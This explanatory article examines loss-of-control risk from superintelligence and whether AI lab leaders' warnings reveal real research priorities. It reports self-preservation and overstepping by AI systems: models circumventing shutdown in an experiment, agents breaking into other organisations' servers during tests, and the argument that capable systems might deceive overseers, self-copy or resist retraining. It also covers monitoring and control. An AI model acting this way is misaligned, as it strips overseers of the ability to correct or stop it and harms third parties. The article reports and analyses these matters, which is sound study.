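# Warnings about rogue superintelligence and the research priorities of AI labs

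## Loss of control, the leading labs and what counts as a research priority

In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Since 2023, the people who run the leading AI companies have said publicly that they fear it, and some have said that preventing it is now their main work. The same companies spend billions of dollars a year on making their systems more capable. The warnings sometimes reflect how a company uses its computing power, staff and time, but not always. To tell when they do, a reader needs to know what the feared event is and which parts of a company's effort outsiders can see.

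### Superintelligence and loss of control

The warnings mostly concern superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it. In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo any human at every intellectual activity. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* gives Good's definition alongside a current one. The current definition comes from a petition by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute to halt the development of such systems, and describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Superintelligence is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) uses the word superintelligence for that reason.

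Definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official ones. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts, uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Newspapers use a much looser standard. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) "goes rogue" when it acts beyond its assigned task. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Those agents went rogue in the everyday sense,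 but they would meet the Safety Report's definition only if nobody could get them back under control.

People can also lose control without any machine working against them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both the passive case, in which people cede control, and the active case, in which AI systems undermine control measures in pursuit of their own goals. "Rogue superintelligence" refers to the active case. In the passive case, competition or trust might lead people to hand over so many decisions that nobody can follow them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and ties control to setting goals and reliably reaching them. On this view, people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence.

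Two kinds of work are meant to prevent loss of control. Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Control, in the narrower technical sense, means restraining a system whether or not its goals are right. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) state in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment with the developer's aims is sufficient for control but not necessary, because strong enough safeguards might restrain even an unaligned system. One such safeguard is monitoring, in which staff or other AI models watch what a system does, and where possible how it reasons, to catch harmful behaviour.

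Both kinds of work get harder as systems improve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common alignment method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that such methods would not scale to superintelligence because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Aligning a system more capable than its supervisors is now called superalignment, and Singh (2026) writes in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that it still has no proven method.

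### Why a capable system might resist correction

The argument that a system with slightly wrong goals could resist correction does not depend on the system having malice or feelings.

1. Developers do not write a model's goals line by line. They train the model on data and rewards and then judge it by its behaviour, so a goal can come out slightly wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers once trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
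2. Whatever the goal, a system will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's illustration, which NDTV retold in a September 2026 explainer, is a machine with the sole task of making paperclips. It would gather resources and resist shutdown, since a machine that is off makes no paperclips.
3. Keeping the goal helps in the same way. If developers retrain the system towards a better goal, the present one goes unfulfilled. Many partly learned goals therefore give an AI a reason to avoid further updates, as Hudson pointed out in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025).
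4. A weak system can do nothing about this. A sufficiently capable one could behave well while developers are watching, copy itself to other computers, or talk someone into leaving it on.

If the steps of this argument hold, developers have to find the error before the system is capable enough to stop them from correcting it. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that holds the strongest form of the argument, expects an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

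The inference from "staying on would help" to "the system will try to stay on" is weaker than it looks. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, observes that a system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and these can outweigh the benefit of staying on. The argument must also hold in the specific situations where the system's actions would lead to catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would wreck most goals too. It supports the frightening conclusion only if the system gives human welfare little or no weight, or pursues something else that outweighs it. The dispute is therefore about how much weight training leads a system to give each goal. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that nobody knew how to make sure these weights would be good, but Thorstad objects that nobody has shown them to be bad.

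Experiments have not settled whether AI models pose a risk of loss of control. Thorstad examines a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, circumvented the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Some of the resistance was therefore probably confusion about instructions, and the task involved nothing harmful.

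Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties that a system would need to escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence and explicitly not a probability. The most common weakness was external validity, as no study gave good grounds for thinking that behaviour in an artificial test would carry over to real use. The studies cover models only up to mid-2025. The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence about real use because they happened on real servers, although an intrusion that people discover and stop falls far short of a system that they cannot stop. Given this evidence, lab chiefs could sincerely disagree about whether to fear losing control.

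Researchers call a system corrigible if, among other things, it tolerates its developers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. Thorstad finds that the available technical remedies for loss of control reduce a model's performance, and calls this loss a "safety tax". Hudson proposes a construction meant to avoid the loss, which has so far been tested in small simulated worlds and through prompts to language models.

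### The labs and who decides in them

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT under chief executive Sam Altman, and Anthropic, which makes Claude under Dario Amodei, are rivals whose main business is AI. Both were pursuing stock market listings in September 2026, according to NDTV. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, and Meta's lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, are parts of much larger companies and share computing power with cloud customers and recommender systems. The research group Epoch AI's first guess is that each lab gets about half of its parent's computing power. Elon Musk's lab is xAI. He also runs the rocket company SpaceX, which, according to Epoch AI, has built data centres quickly and rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google.

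Microsoft holds rights to OpenAI's models but also builds its own through a Superintelligence team, which Ali Farhadi was leading by August 2026 (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, still had no product in July 2026, but it expected an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia to increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports that the company has over 50 employees and $7 billion in funding. Because safety is in the company's name and founding purpose, an outsider can hardly separate its safety work from the rest of its work.

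Three posts come up repeatedly. The chief executive decides budgets and release dates and speaks to investors and governments. A chief scientist, a chief research officer or both set the direction of research. The head of alignment leads the work on making models do what their developers intend, and usually has to ask someone more senior for resources. In 2023 Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and Jan Leike its head of alignment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the chief research officer, Mark Chen, had put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new title was vice president of research and safety.

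"Safety" in such titles covers more than loss of control. OpenAI distinguished its 2023 work on superintelligence from its existing work on misuse, disinformation, bias and users' overreliance on chatbots. A lab can therefore have a large safety staff but only a few people working on keeping control of future systems.

### Why teams compete for compute

Compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, is a lab's scarcest resource. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text and other data over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The lab then runs final tests and releases the model. These stages compete for chips and time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and thinks market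 pressure probably kept the company from taking longer and using more.

The training runs that produce released models take only a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on those final runs. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they put the share at 12% and 23%. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic training data and models that are never released. Alignment researchers draw on this same pool, so their experiments compete with product research for time on the chips.

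Safety teams also need a lot of compute. OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research at roughly human level, then run it on vast amounts of compute. The company also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods would detect them. Even as labs acquire more compute, safety teams still compete for it, because customers' use of the models draws on the same supply. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, about three times its 2025 budget, and that Anthropic was looking for more compute as demand for its models rose.

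### What an outsider can observe

A lab prioritizes a problem when it gives the problem resources that other work could have used. Five things show this, some more clearly than others: the share of compute, the number and seniority of staff, leaders' time, published output, and whether safety work can delay a model.

The share of compute is the most direct measure of a lab's research priorities, but also the hardest to get because, as Denain and Wu note, companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. A percentage also means little unless we know what it is a percentage of, since a tenth of a lab's research compute is much less than a tenth of all its compute.

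Staff numbers are easier to find, through job advertisements and professional profiles. Seniority matters too, because a team of junior researchers is unlikely to win chips from a chief scientist who wants them for other work. Both staff and compute are hard to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began as alignment work but also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, so an engineer working on it could be counted as either alignment or product staff.

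Reorganisations show how a company allocates its leaders' time. In March 2026 Microsoft relieved its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, of responsibility for the Copilot assistant so that he could focus entirely on superintelligence, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman 'freed up' for superintelligence push*. "Working on superintelligence" can mean building it or keeping control of it, and only the details of the job show which is meant. In Suleyman's case, the stated purpose was to build better models.

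Safety's share of a lab's published papers may well exceed its share of the lab's work, because a lab has commercial reasons to keep its best methods for improving models secret and fewer reasons to hide its safety findings. Counting papers can also understate safety work, since a monitoring system that a lab builds for its own use may never appear in a paper.

Whether safety work can delay a model is the most telling of the five, because a delay costs the lab money and lets rivals gain ground. In the memo that announced OpenAI's reorganisation, quoted by PYMNTS, Chen wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly. That leaves less time for testing between training and release. Chen also told the press that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. A role in those decisions is weaker than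 the power to stop a launch, and outsiders see that power used only when a launch is delayed. Embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's, may be able to see more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first such groups to examine the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

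### Forecasts, declarations and pledges

Lab leaders' statements about the danger fall into three kinds. Imagine the chief executive of an invented lab giving a speech.

- A forecast of danger: "AI far smarter than us could slip out of our control within ten years."
- A declaration of what the speaker works on: "I now spend most of my week on alignment."
- A pledge of resources: "Our alignment team will get a tenth of the compute we own today, until the end of next year."

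Someone can sincerely make the forecast, which is about the world, without ever working on the problem. The declaration is about how one person spends their time. Colleagues can check it, but outsiders can check it only in part, and the speaker is free to change course next month. The pledge specifies an amount, a recipient and a date, so anyone with access to the accounts could find out if it were broken. It still needs careful wording, because if the invented lab triples its compute within a year, a tenth of what it owns today will be about 3% of what it owns then.

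Statements often combine a forecast, a declared research priority and a pledge of resources. In July 2023, OpenAI forecast that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. In the same announcement, it said that Sutskever had made the problem his core research focus, and it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. Many of the 2026 warnings are only forecasts. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI eliminates all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's research focus is clear from the job, but the estimate doesn't show how much of Anthropic's compute goes to the same problem.

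## When a warning is evidence of a priority

A statement like Hubinger's can still be evidence of what a lab does with its compute. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a lab is to make the statement if it puts loss of control first than if it does not. Economists have studied the same problem in job applicants, who know their own ability and have reasons to exaggerate it.

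### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, not binding, and impossible to verify. Such a message can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company that must give a worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one without knowing her ability. If Sally would be happier in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

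Most real cases fall between these. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender who wants the receiver to believe a somewhat exaggerated version of the truth. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a rough range, but reveals more when the two sides want similar things.

A simple version of the model, with invented numbers, shows why vague claims can be credible when exact ones are not. Suppose a lab's commitment to preventing loss of control is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lab wants outsiders to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. Exact figures would be worthless, because every lab would inflate them. But two vague claims can be credible if labs below 0.3 say "we take this seriously" and labs above 0.3 say "this comes first". Outsiders then guess the average of each group, 0.15 or 0.65. A lab at 0.2 wants them to guess 0.3, and 0.15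 is closer to that than 0.65 is, so the lab honestly makes the weaker claim. If labs wanted outsiders to overestimate their commitment by 0.25 or more, no claim would carry any information.

Listeners can always rationally ignore cheap talk, and if they do, the speaker may as well babble. Farrell and Rabin think this is an absurd description of people who share a language. People start from what the words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

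Lab chiefs usually speak to several audiences at once, which affects how credible their warnings are. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, give the example of a firm that wants bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not. It would mislead each in private, but a public claim that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other, so its public claims may be credible. However, a firm that would be honest with investors alone may mislead them if a potential competitor is listening. A public warning about superintelligence might attract worried researchers but scare off cautious customers, which would make it more believable. If investors, recruits and regulators all respond in the lab's favour, the additional audiences don't make the warning more credible.

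### Costly signals

Actions may be credible when talk is not. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are, but education costs the more productive ones less. In his example, one group is worth 1 to the employer and pays 1 for each unit of education, while the other is worth 2 and pays ½. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else.

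- The less productive group stays out if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, which means *y*\* must be above 1.
- The more productive group gets the education if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means *y*\* must be below 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even though education makes nobody more productive in the example. The signal works because it costs less for people who have the quality. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

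An expensive act by a lab is a costly signal only if a lab that did not mean it would be unlikely to pay for it. Holding back a model reveals a priority only if labs that care about loss of control are more willing to give up the revenue than labs that don't, for instance because their leaders count the reduced danger as a gain. A delay caused by a chip shortage may cost just as much but reveal nothing about priorities.

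Spence's applicants need costly signals partly because they enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Frontier labs make public statements often, so a lie can hurt them later. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and, at the other, verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold facts but not lie about them. A forecast of catastrophe is close to cheap talk, while an audited compute figure would be close to verifiable disclosure. A dated pledge of resources falls in between, since breaking it damages a lab's reputation only if somebody finds out. When facts are verifiable, silence is also informative. A lab that used an impressive share of its compute for alignment would have a reason to publish the figure, although it might withhold it to avoid helping rivals.

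### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab puts loss of control first. Out of 1,000 such labs, 300 would put it first and 700 would not.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 labs, 300 make loss of control their top research priority, so an outsider gives any one lab a 30% chance of having that priority. If those 300 labs each have an 80% chance of issuing a public warning and the other 700 each have a 50% chance, about 240 of the first group and 350 of the second will warn. A warning therefore raises the outsider's estimate for a lab from 30% to about 41% (240 of 590).

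Suppose 40% of the committed labs would make a costly delay, but only 5% of the rest would. That gives 120 delays from committed labs and 35 from the others, so a lab that delays has about a 77% chance (120 out of 155) of being committed. The delay is stronger evidence than the warning because a committed lab is eight times as likely as another lab to delay, but only 1.6 times as likely to warn. Not delaying is much weaker evidence, because most committed labs don't delay either. It lowers the chance that a lab is committed only from 30% to about 21%.

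The two ratios can be multiplied only if, among labs with the same priorities, those that delay are no more likely to warn than those that do not. The starting odds of 3 to 7, times 1.6 for the warning and 8 for the delay, then come to about 5.5 to 1, or 85%. But often one event causes both the delay and the warning. Suppose a model breaks into another company's servers, the lab postpones its next release, and the chief executive gives a speech explaining why. Practically any lab that postponed a release would give that speech. All 155 labs that delay then also warn, so the warning adds no evidence and the probability stays at 77%.

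The break-in may also make the delay weaker evidence of commitment. If customers and regulators were so alarmed that 90% of committed labs and 60% of the others would postpone a release, the delay would raise the probability that the lab is committed from 30% to only about 39%.

In Spence's model, the employer learns the true probabilities by hiring many people and seeing how they turn out. But there are only a few frontier labs, and outsiders rarely learn afterwards what a lab's priorities were, so they have to estimate the probabilities by judgement. Careful people can therefore disagree about what the same delay shows.

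### Decoupling

Even a sincere announcement may not change daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many departments, policies and procedures under pressure from the law, the professions and public opinion, whether or not they help the work. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, but following them closely can reduce efficiency, so organisations let their daily activity differ from their formal structure, which sociologists call decoupling. They keep goals vague, avoid inspecting results, and rely on everyone's good faith. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals describe their job as treating patients, which is easier to show than curing them.

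Decoupling is most likely where outsiders find it hard to judge the output, and Meyer and Rowan name research and development units as one such case. Alignment research fits this description well because, while a customer can tell whether a chatbot writes working code, nobody can yet check whether a lab's methods would control a superintelligence. The theory predicts that labs will have similar safety teams and documents but differ a good deal in what those teams can do, and that labs will be reluctant to let outsiders inspect the work.

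A gap between policy and practice does not require deceit. Meyer and Rowan say that the displays of confidence are "in no way fraudulent" and can commit staff to making things work. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure departed from their policies for different reasons. Where local units responded without firm-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes just emerged. A broken compute pledge is therefore good evidence about a lab's priorities, but weaker evidence that its leaders were lying when they made it.

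Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, think a different gap has become more common, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does little for the goal. They expect this "means-ends" decoupling to bring complicated internal structures and constant reform, and often to draw resources away from core goals. A lab that gave alignment a fifth of its compute, as promised, would show that it gave the problem priority, but it could still be no closer to controlling superintelligence.

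### Why leaders might warn

The simplest explanation for the warnings is that lab leaders believe them. In September 2026, Amodei cautioned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) judged that Amodei and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". This is one reporter's impression of two people, though he has long experience in weighing corporate claims. Sincere people can also be wrong. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger, according to the Washington State broadcaster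 TVW.

A leader who fears superintelligence may still conclude that the best response is to build it first and more carefully than anyone else. That leader could then use most of the lab's compute to improve capability.

Others think the warnings are marketing, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. The best reply comes from the law professor Peter Salib (2024), who argues in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that companies do not normally tell customers that their product might kill them. Makers of cigarettes and opioids hid the dangers. The comparison is imperfect, since cigarettes harmed existing customers, while most warnings about superintelligence concern a future system and may leave customers feeling safe with the current one. AI labs also have enough money at stake to give them a motive for such marketing. Anthropic went public in November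 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, suspects a political motive. In October 2025 he accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour Anthropic over its competitors. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, and Altman agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead, in a reply reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had enough of a lead to slow down without a new approval regime or relief from antitrust law. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the calls were another bid for regulatory capture, or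 an election-season stunt.

Sacks reasonably asks labs to back their warnings with a sacrifice, but he reads too much into its absence. Two rival labs might each prefer that both slow down, yet refuse to do so alone for fear of losing customers to the other. Sacks himself thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, which gives a worried lab another reason to hesitate. If even committed labs seldom slow down alone, a lab's failure to do so is weak evidence that it isn't committed.

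Sacks also offered a legal and commercial explanation. The labs face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, he thought it was good business to trade some power for reliability. Stricter liability rules would strengthen this motive. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe's stricter rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Meyer and Rowan observed that using accepted techniques helps an organisation avoid claims of negligence. But a public warning is poor legal protection, because a plaintiff can use it to show that the company foresaw the danger.

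Warnings may also help with hiring. Salib called OpenAI arguably the best place in the world for top researchers who were seriously worried about AI risk, and a lab that wants such people has a reason to say it shares their concern. Once hired, these researchers find out how much compute their team gets. Leike complained of struggling for compute when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. A lab that recruits this way must put some resources into safety or risk losing the people it attracted.

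These explanations lead to different expectations about resources.

| Explanation | Where resources would go | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief, with loss of control put first | Safety work that grows as models become more capable, including work that outsiders never hear about | Safety teams lose compute while leaders' warnings get stronger |
| Marketing | Publications and demonstrations that attract attention, especially near launches and share sales | Expensive safety work that the lab keeps quiet |
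| Shaping regulation | Policy staff, and compliance work that smaller rivals could not afford | The lab slows down and asks for nothing in return |
| Recruiting | Visible alignment teams with enough compute to keep their members | The lab keeps warning after it stops hiring safety researchers |
| Legal and reputational cover | Testing, security and record-keeping for products already in use | Large sums for controlling systems that do not exist yet |

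### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Other critics object to the effect of the warnings, whatever the motive. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) traces this argument through the popular press. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says it takes attention away from more important problems. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also wanted the focus on current issues, so the argument has had supporters inside the industry. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk also encourages investment and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate about regulation.

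Swoboda and colleagues doubt the causal claims. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the growth and the worry. They add that more investment could fund work on both present and future risks. Their assessment is not neutral, because one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies more simply to the *Nature* editorial, asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

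Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like *The New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

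The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which people in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, though, readers of existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

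The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about everything else, at least right afterward. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open how the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A lab could move staff from bias and misinformation to superintelligence without changing anyone's opinion about either. If that happened, the critics would be right about the lab's resources even though the public had not been distracted.

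### Several motives at once

These explanations are compatible. Albergotti quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned about alignment but called the company's mission hypocritical because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem. People involved with the same lab may also have different reasons. A researcher may write a warning out of fear, while the policy team likes its effect on a bill and investors take it as a sign that the company expects its product to change the world.

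A commercial benefit makes a warning less informative without making it insincere. In the worked example, half of the labs that did not put loss of control first warned anyway. If warnings became so profitable that 80% of these labs gave them, the same proportion as among the committed labs, then hearing a warning would leave the outsider's estimate that a lab is committed at 30%. To learn more, the outsider would have to look for acts that address the danger but do little for sales, hiring, lobbying or legal defence, such as giving scarce compute to alignment experiments that the lab never publicises.

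## What lab leaders have said, 2023 to 2026

The first prominent warning of the period came mostly from people outside the leading labs. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as machines that might outsmart and replace people. Musk signed the letter, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and he announced his own lab, xAI, that July. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

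All three lab heads did sign the next statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. By signing, the heads of three leading labs went on record as taking extinction seriously. But the statement wasn't addressed to anyone and proposed no action, so a lab head could sign it without changing how the lab worked.

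That month Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also published a post on governing superintelligence, which they expected to have "power beyond any technology yet created". The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their request not to apply similar standards to technology far below that level, which in 2023 included everything OpenAI sold. They also raised the option of an international agreement to limit how fast frontier capability could grow each year, but proposed no figure. In July, the company pledged a specific share of its compute to its new Superalignment team.

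### The turn to opportunity

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that nobody had a proven playbook for reaching AGI, and that they believed in its "tremendous upside" and in working on the serious risks. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprints their statement.

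Axios explains the thinking behind the reply. OpenAI's founders feared in 2015 that AGI might escape human control. The company later decided that the safest course was to release the technology to many people quickly, so that they could get used to it and expose its flaws. A leader who believes this sees a product launch as a safety measure and can sincerely warn about superintelligence while hurrying to release the next model.

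In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also wrote about the benefits powerful AI could bring to health, growth and peace.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, but Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk, Zuckerberg and Suleyman did not. Agreeing in 2023 that preventing extinction was a priority had required nothing of lab leaders, whereas the ban would have stopped them from developing what several of them had said they were building. Not signing is therefore weak evidence that they had stopped worrying, as is refusing to slow down unless other labs do.

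OpenAI issued its own warning the next month, writing that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them" (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). This rule covers only deployment, so a lab could train a superintelligence and experiment with it internally without breaking the rule. OpenAI also wanted research to inform a decision on whether to slow development so that people could study systems capable of recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human help.

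### Amodei in January 2026

Amodei returned to the dangers in January 2026 with a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He was worried about what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it might be only a year or two away. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

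Amodei was just as concerned with how people talked about the danger. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the "least sensible voices" had risen to the top, with quasi-religious language and demands for extreme action, and that a backlash was inevitable. By 2025, he argued, political decisions were driven by AI's opportunities and not its risks, even though real danger was considerably closer. He wanted companies to take voluntary measures and governments to start with limited rules. Anything much stronger would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". He did not propose slowing down, which he considered fundamentally impossible at the time because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*. Quartz read the essay partly as a positioning statement.

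Altman's statements from the same months put more emphasis on which people control AI. In *Our principles* (2026), published in April, he promised widespread flourishing and worried that a small group might end up holding the power. He repeated that worry in August, in an interview covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026). A lab could act on this worry by selling its models more widely.

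### A thousand employees

On 28 July 2026, about a week after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for people to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

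The signatories included Pachocki and Chen of OpenAI, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and Amodei. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of 1,134 names that evening in a copy titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate, made at about the same time, of the share of each company's staff who had signed.

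| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | no estimate |

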